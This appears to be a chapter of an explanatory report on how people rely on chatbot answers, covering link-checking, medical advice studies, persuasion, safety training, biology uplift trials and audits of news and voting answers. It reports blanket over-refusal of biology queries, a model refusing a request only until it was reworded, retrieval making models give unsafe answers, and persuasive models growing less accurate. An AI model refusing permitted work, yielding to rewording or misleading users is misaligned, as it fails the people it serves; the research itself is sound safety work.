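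In that experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. People opened a link for 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still got most questions wrong, but they got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links may not account for all of that difference, because careful people may be more likely to open them.

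Other experiments have found somewhat higher rates:

- In the 2024 study of hedges, people opened a link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group. They reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some had apparently only read the list, and one wrote that a link title agreeing with the AI was enough.
- In a smaller study by the 2025 team, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. Being watched probably made them more careful.

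Surveys that ask people whether they click links seem to overstate how often they do. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a publishers' trade body with an interest in the result. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode. None of these figures comes from logs of ordinary use, where people aren't paid to get the answer right.

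Readers who don't open a link may still rely on the name next to it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports from the same survey that trust in an answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the outlet it cited, about 25% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Relying on the name is sensible if the outlet published the claim, but if the chatbot has misread the article, the reader is trusting the outlet for something it never published.

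People seem to notice that sources are a weak point. In a study by Müller and colleagues, 193 people tried to provoke mistakes from chatbots and then rated the chatbots on a scale from −1 to 1. They gave factual accuracy 0.34, the ability to verify sources 0.18, and the honesty of the presentation 0.09. The researchers didn't check the answers, so these ratings are only impressions of reliability.

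### What clarifying questions do to the reader

Asking which state a voter lives in makes a correct answer possible, but it may also make the voter less careful with that answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

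One of each participant's three recommendations met all the requirements listed on the screen. The other two each broke one requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks when the requirement was one week. Nobody had told the participants to look for mistakes.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
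| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

When the assistant asked questions, people accepted more of its recommendations, and the increase was about as large for flawed recommendations as for correct ones. The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere, and they were also less likely to point the mistake out. The questions made people more satisfied but did not change their ratings of trust, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

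The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. It also kept the number of mistakes fixed, whereas a real clarifying question often prevents one. It is worth asking the Utah voter which state they live in, but someone who has just typed "Utah" may be more willing to believe "your form must be postmarked by 23 October" because the chatbot asked for their state before answering.

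### Where medical advice got lost

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) randomly assigned people to research products with either a chatbot or a search engine. Those with the chatbot finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the chatbot's information was reliable, but they relied too much on the chatbot when it was wrong.

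A much larger experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), found that people could do badly even with models that could give the right answer. The experiment included 1,298 adults in the UK. Each person read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

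Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

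When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition more than 90% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which implies that somewhat under half of that group did so. All four groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, with 43% of choices correct overall, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone.

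The table shows where the relevant conditions disappeared.

| Model | Named when given the full scenario | Mentioned in the conversation | In the person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first column to the second happened mostly because people didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

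Leaving out one detail about a symptom could lead to dangerous advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. When one added that the headache had come on suddenly, GPT-4o correctly said to seek emergency care. It advised the other, who left this out, to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model. The model also failed to ask how the headache began. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors question them.

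The drop from the second column to the third happened after the model had given the right information. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The chatbot had not given them a usable way to choose among its suggestions. Some people may have believed a suggestion but not written it down, which would make the drop look larger than it was. That can't explain why their choices about what to do were no better than the control group's.

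Ordinary tests didn't predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. When the team had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. It was better than real people at describing symptoms and taking advice.

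The models date from 2024, and the participants were neither ill nor frightened. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it wasn't the main problem here. A newer model would help these users more if it asked better questions and made its most important suggestion easier to notice. Testing whether it does requires real people.

### What people learn

People may learn less when they get an answer from a language model, even if the answer is right. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people researched a topic with ChatGPT or with a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, and the search users seemed to engage more deeply with the subject. The paper also describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they felt more engaged but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

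Melumad and Yun reached a similar conclusion in 2025 in experiments comparing a model's summary with ordinary web results. People who had learned from the summary then wrote sparser and less original advice about the topic, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. This supports part of Shah and Bender's argument for lists of results, which is that people learn partly through the work of comparing sources.

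Studies in education are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, which generally found moderate to large gains in achievement from using language models. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials, with 955 participants in total, of personalised learning aids for health professions students, and found an average gain in knowledge of about half a standard deviation. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

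These findings may not conflict, because a tutoring program can make a student practise, while a chatbot that answers the question removes the need to. Someone who only wants to know a registration deadline does not need the practice.

### Persuasion

Readers can also believe something because the model argues well for it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments and using larger models mattered less. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the model to make many factual claims, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

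This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found with explanations. A long, detailed answer convinces people whether or not the details are true, because few people check them. Developers therefore can't use readers' agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Designs that help, and the time they take

In the 2024 experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on each question with or without first-person hedges. In the group with impersonal hedges, however, a hedged answer took about 23 seconds longer than an unhedged one. The main drawback of first-person hedges is that people like the assistant less, which gives a company a reason to leave the hedges out.

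In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to an answer that already had an explanation made people take about 13 seconds longer if the answer was right and 23 seconds longer if it was wrong. People who opened a link took 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't. If a model is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did in the experiment, links would add about 24 minutes over 100 questions and lead to about two more right answers. The extra time is worth it for a medical question or a voting deadline, but not for trivia.

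Highlighting doubtful parts of an answer could direct that effort to where it matters, but the evidence is mixed. In the shopping study, colour-coding information by the system's confidence substantially increased how often people spotted mistakes. It improved their decisions and left most other measures unchanged. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got much less encouraging results. They gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and showed the model's uncertainty in one of three ways:

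- Colouring individual words made people agree with the model more.
- A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning made them less confident in their own answers and less likely to look things up.
- A single score for the whole answer also made them less confident, but didn't reduce checking.

None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because of the quality of the confidence scores. The researchers deliberately used common scoring methods without selecting for good estimates, and such methods are often overconfident about wrong answers. Readers may then assume that an uncoloured word has been checked. The displays also differed in form and detail, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

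Other designs make answers easier to check. Müller and colleagues cite work showing that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to verify, but not when they only look authoritative. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions that prompted people to think about an answer's reasoning helped them spot flawed claims. Such questions come after the answer and are about it, whereas the questions that made people less careful came before the answer and were about people's preferences.

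For the Utah voter, a chatbot could quote the line from the state's calendar, including the words "received by", directly above its own sentence. A reader who compared the two would catch the mistake about the postmark in a few seconds, without opening the source page.

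## Answering questions where the information can do harm

A chatbot can quote its source correctly and still do harm. If the reader wants to build a weapon, a correct answer is more dangerous than a hallucinated one because it can help them hurt other people. A careless answer can also hurt the person who asked. If they have chest pain, accuracy helps, but the answer also has to make clear how urgently they need a doctor.

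### Refusing by topic

Developers first dealt with dangerous information by training models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. But a user with bad intentions can disguise them by rewording the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question that asked for exactly the same information. The model answered the version that read like an engineering exercise, giving figures, but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

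A developer can make the model stricter, but then it refuses more harmless questions, a fault known as over-refusal. Because dangerous questions are rare, harmless ones can make up most of what a strict filter blocks. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. For every million questions, it would block 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones.

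Anthropic knowingly accepted this drawback with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect particular subjects, sent these queries to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

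In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut rerouted biology queries by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could then help with lab results and symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't include the rate at which the classifier missed them.

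Published over-refusal rates can hide a block like this. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but the tests covered areas such as user wellbeing and political bias. A biology student would have had harmless requests refused much more often.

### Grading the answer instead of the question

Yuan and colleagues propose safe-completions, a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Under this method, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier, whatever the user seems to want. In the first stage, a model reads the safety policy for a type of request and writes example answers in one of three forms: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model removes the unsafe examples. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples to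 answer in the same way without seeing the policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two scores. The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1, and a refusal can earn some of it by being informative. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A worried owner or a thief might ask, "How do thieves steal cars without the key?" OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods. The table gives invented scores for a refusal and for answers at three levels of detail.

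| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Thieves exploit weaknesses in keyless entry; a steering lock and a signal-blocking pouch for the key both help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A closer account of how each kind of attack works, without equipment or steps | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Tools and instructions for a particular car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

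The overview gets the highest reward. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the full instructions would get 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55. Multiplying the scores removes any reward for a seriously unsafe answer, but it can still favor an answer with mild violations. If the closer account had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.64, higher than the overview's. The method therefore depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

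The policy makes one exception based on intent, requiring the model to decline even the overview if the user announces a plan to steal a neighbour's car.

### How safe-completions compare with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Of the two versions, the one trained with safe-completions gave safer answers to dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and was about as safe overall on openly malicious requests. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 on malicious ones.

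They also asked human reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts, chosen with a focus on illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy or the models' names.

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training → safe-completions | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% |
| o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, a judge model rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

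The controlled pair is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that pair, the largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain may come from more informative refusals. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

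A developer can improve refusals without changing which requests the model declines. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal activity so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### When retrieval weakens safety training

Giving a model carefully chosen documents can make it less safe, even if it also makes it more accurate. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

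Dangerous text in Wikipedia explains only a small part of the rise in unsafe answers with retrieval. Two judge models found harmful answers in 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs. Even when the paragraphs were harmless, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, up from 3.6% without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.7%.

Models sometimes used harmless material for harmful purposes. One model, given a passage on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, wrote a speech promoting denial. Models also added dangerous details they had learned in training, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that learned refusals don't carry over to summarising sources because it looks unlike the requests in safety training. Giving a model a single paragraph could change its behaviour, and giving it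 more paragraphs tended to make its behaviour worse.

Gemma 7B seemed to be an exception because it gave slightly fewer unsafe answers with harmless documents than without them. But it also refused 22.2% of ordinary questions that came with documents. Its refusals came from difficulty using retrieved text rather than from caution.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and an automatic classifier judged the answers, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. But a company that adds search to a model still has to repeat the safety tests on the complete system, with harmless documents as well as planted ones. It also needs new attack prompts, because prompts that worked on a model alone failed when documents surrounded them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for such systems.

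### Different access for different users

A virologist and an anonymous stranger can ask the same question, so a company can check identities in advance rather than guess who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use it.

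By default, Mythos customers must allow their data to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards lowered Fable's score only slightly on one test of scientific research tasks, to 74.6% compared with 75.3% for Mythos. Anthropic lists only a Mythos score for protein design, which is closer to the restricted subjects.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

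Vetting lets a company keep the public safeguards strict while still giving some specialists access to the model. It works best for people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student, an independent researcher or a small clinic may have an equally good reason to ask but no practical way to prove it. Vetting also can't prevent an approved user from misusing the model or losing control of an account, which is one reason to keep monitoring.

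### How much the models help a novice

All these restrictions are based on the assumption that a model gives people abilities they wouldn't otherwise have, an effect researchers call uplift. Tests of models' knowledge suggest that they could. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests don't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

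*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with safety classifiers switched off.

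Four of the 77 people who had access to language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

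Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements. These novices got much less help from the models than would be expected from the models' test scores, as did the people who used chatbots for invented medical scenarios in Bean and colleagues' study.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it can't show how much models help people who already have some training.

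This result is even weaker evidence about current models. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and several generations of models have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. By contrast, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested work done on a computer, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

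*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which involved expert teams but no physical experiments. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. The model's help with research has clearly grown, but it would take a new trial to find out how much of that help would be useful in a laboratory.

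### Grading medical advice

For the person asking about their own health, the danger usually lies in what an answer leaves out or how it ranks the options. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tries to measure this. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each. A criterion can add up to 10 points or take off up to 10, and a judge model decides which criteria the answer meets:

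$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a user says that one side of their father's face has suddenly drooped, a possible sign of a stroke. A hypothetical rubric gives 10 points for saying to call an ambulance, 6 for saying so first, and 4 for asking when the symptoms began, and it deducts 8 for suggesting that he rest and see how he feels. An answer that asks about timing but doesn't mention the ambulance until its fourth paragraph earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. One that recommends an ambulance only if rest doesn't help might earn 2 of 20, or 10%. Scoring by atomic claims could rate both answers highly, because every claim in them might be true.

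When HealthBench came out, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% in August of the same year. These scores are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to today's models. An average can also hide an occasional dangerous answer, and the benchmark doesn't measure what people do after reading the answers.

### When to send someone to emergency care

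One theme of HealthBench is whether a model recognises an emergency, including cases where the urgency depends on a detail the user hasn't given. The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If missing an emergency does harm $L$ and an unnecessary visit costs $c$, the answer should recommend emergency care when the probability of an emergency is above

$$\frac{c}{c + L}$$

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, a model should recommend hospital when the chance of an emergency is above 1%. It should therefore often recommend hospital to people who are probably fine. But if it does so for every headache, users can't tell which ones are serious, and they may start to ignore the advice.

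Asking the user a question can help, as long as it doesn't delay care that is already clearly needed. The answer to "Did the headache come on suddenly?" could move the probability well above or below the threshold. Since the user may not reply, the first message should also include advice they can use without replying, such as "If it came on suddenly, call an ambulance now."

### Conversations with people in crisis

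When someone is thinking about suicide, details about methods could help them hurt themselves, but a flat refusal could end the conversation when they most need it to continue. The model should withhold the methods, ask directly whether the person is in immediate danger, give a crisis line that works in their country, and encourage them to contact someone they trust.

Companies build this behaviour partly through training and partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions the user doesn't see. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its own website had largely fixed this. Anthropic also found that such instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Changing a system prompt is quick, but another company that builds an app on the same model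 may not include those instructions, in which case safety tests of the website are of little use for judging the app.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might give a crisis line's number when someone first mentions suicide, then respond badly many messages later. Tests that use a single message would miss this.

### How much to withhold

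Anthropic argues for caution because of the worst outcome, a biological attack that could be catastrophic and irreversible. People planning one know how to make their questions look like ordinary research. If a filter frustrates biologists, a company can apologise and loosen it later, as Anthropic did, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given.

Withholding information also does harm, though the people it affects are harder to count. Anthropic points out that researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. Often people can use the same fact to protect themselves or to hurt someone. A parent needs to know which cleaning products never to mix, but someone who wants to misuse that information can learn it from the same warning,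 however it is worded. A person whose question a chatbot refuses to answer may also get the answer from a forum that adds no warning.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. When the worst realistic outcome is thousands of deaths, blocking many legitimate requests is defensible, especially if specialists can get access another way. The trial with novices doesn't undermine that, because it was too small to rule out a substantial effect and used older models. For questions about medicines, drugs or household chemicals, the information is usually easy to find and the person most at risk is often the one asking. A filter that blocks every message about overdoses would prevent a model from telling someone who has just taken too many tablets to call poison control or an ambulance immediately, even if they feel well.

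## How public chatbots perform on real questions

Most of the experiments so far test one part of a system, such as its search, its citations or its wording. A public chatbot combines all the parts with the company's filters and hidden instructions, and a fault in any of them can spoil the answer. Audits of finished products measure the combined result.

### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one such audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added slant.

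They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some kind of issue in 81%. The 45% includes more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as a claim that the cited page didn't support or a lack of any sources. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall figure, which would be about 34% without it. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

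Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing varied widely with the subject of the question. It was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

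The prompts may have made the sourcing results worse. Each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would do, and an assistant that found nothing suitable may have cited something unsuitable. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. But they are well placed to notice when a chatbot misreports their journalism.

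The products had improved since the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a harder test, using false claims that were still spreading. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact check. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

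All three gave corrected answers once the fact check was online. This suggests that the models had lacked a reliable page to retrieve, like the chatbots that cited Pravda sites on subjects no reliable outlet had covered. But two Gemini models went on describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real even after a correction was published. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

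### Questions about voting

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about voting and five contained a false or misleading claim. Every model could search the web.

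The team compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model compared each response with these answers, and seven analysts then graded the responses. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Across all six models, 29% of answers were flawed, with about 16% incomplete and 12% outdated or inaccurate.

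ISD treats the 12% as the answers that could seriously mislead a voter. The true share may be higher, because ISD grades an answer as incomplete if following it could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

Many of the errors came from outdated rules. In 2026, Arizona voters have five calendar days after election day to fix a problem with the signature on a postal ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the previous limit of five business days in at least one language. A voter who relied on that answer could act on 10 November, two days after the deadline.

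Models also left out rules that they could state when asked. Utah's postal ballots have a field for four digits of identification, but officials can accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. Voters who don't already know to ask about the digits are therefore less likely to learn about them.

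In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. Nearly two thirds of the drop came from incomplete answers, but the share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. GPT-5.5's answers were still accurate and complete 82% of the time, while the figures for DeepSeek and Muse Spark fell to about 40%. For the question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the share across all models fell from 77% to 42%.

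Some of this gap may arise because models search less often in Spanish. Only a third of ordinary answers without citations were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish. On the questions with false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% in English. Literal translation caused other mistakes, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

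The models refuted 91% of the false claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed no more than 2%. But most of the claims were well known and had been covered by fact-checkers. Each conversation also had only one question, so the models didn't face the repeated pressure that made models abandon correct answers in the UNESCO climate study.

The number and type of citations did not predict accuracy well. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations for the ordinary questions, 95% of them to government pages. Gemini, the next most accurate model, gave 2,648, but only 38% were to government pages.

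A larger test used questions that voters type into Google, taken word for word from popular autocomplete suggestions. The researchers collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Gardner (2026) summarises the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

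In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or wrong fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of outdated or wrong answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. About voting, 32% of attempts to get an answer in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner's summary doesn't explain who graded the answers, and leaves the full methodology to a later report.

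Chatbots make more errors on harder tasks. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses across the United States. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't happening. Mistakes often came from websites that seemed to contain AI-written errors.

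### The same question on different days

ISD asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer differently the next time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. They checked whether answers were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions.

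Full Fact calls the results mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them.

Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly shows whether its errors are consistent, which an average error rate can't show. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. It might get the same tenth of the questions wrong every day, or it might get each question wrong on one day in ten. An audit that asks each question once is likely to report an error rate of about 10% in both cases. Asking again the next day would usually expose an error in the second case, because the answer would change, but never in the first, because the answer would be wrong again.

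### Apps, developer interfaces and moving targets

Companies sometimes reply that an audit tested the wrong product. Full Fact ran its trial with false claims through developer interfaces, which let outside software send questions to a model directly. OpenAI told Full Fact that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that giving the model links to social media posts instead of the images affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks may already have been online for Gemini to find. X, which offers Grok, didn't respond.

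The objection to testing models through developer interfaces is reasonable in principle, because an app can have instructions and election safeguards that the developer interface lacks. ISD accepts that the objection applies to five of its six models. But outsiders can't tell how much these differences matter without testing both versions. The EBU asks companies to publish their own results regularly for each language and market, which would help settle this.

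Products also change while people are studying them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that Google began replacing some written answers with lists of links around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study. It apparently did so more often for election questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. ISD's results from June predate that change, so they can't show whether it helped.

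### Why the error rates differ

Much of the difference between published error rates comes from what each audit counts as one. Suppose 100 answers to voters' questions have these faults, with no answer in more than one row.

| Main fault | Answers |
|---|---|
| No significant fault | 55 |
| States something false or outdated | 10 |
| True, but omits something the voter needs | 12 |
| True, but the cited page doesn't support it | 20 |
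| Presents an opinion as a fact | 3 |

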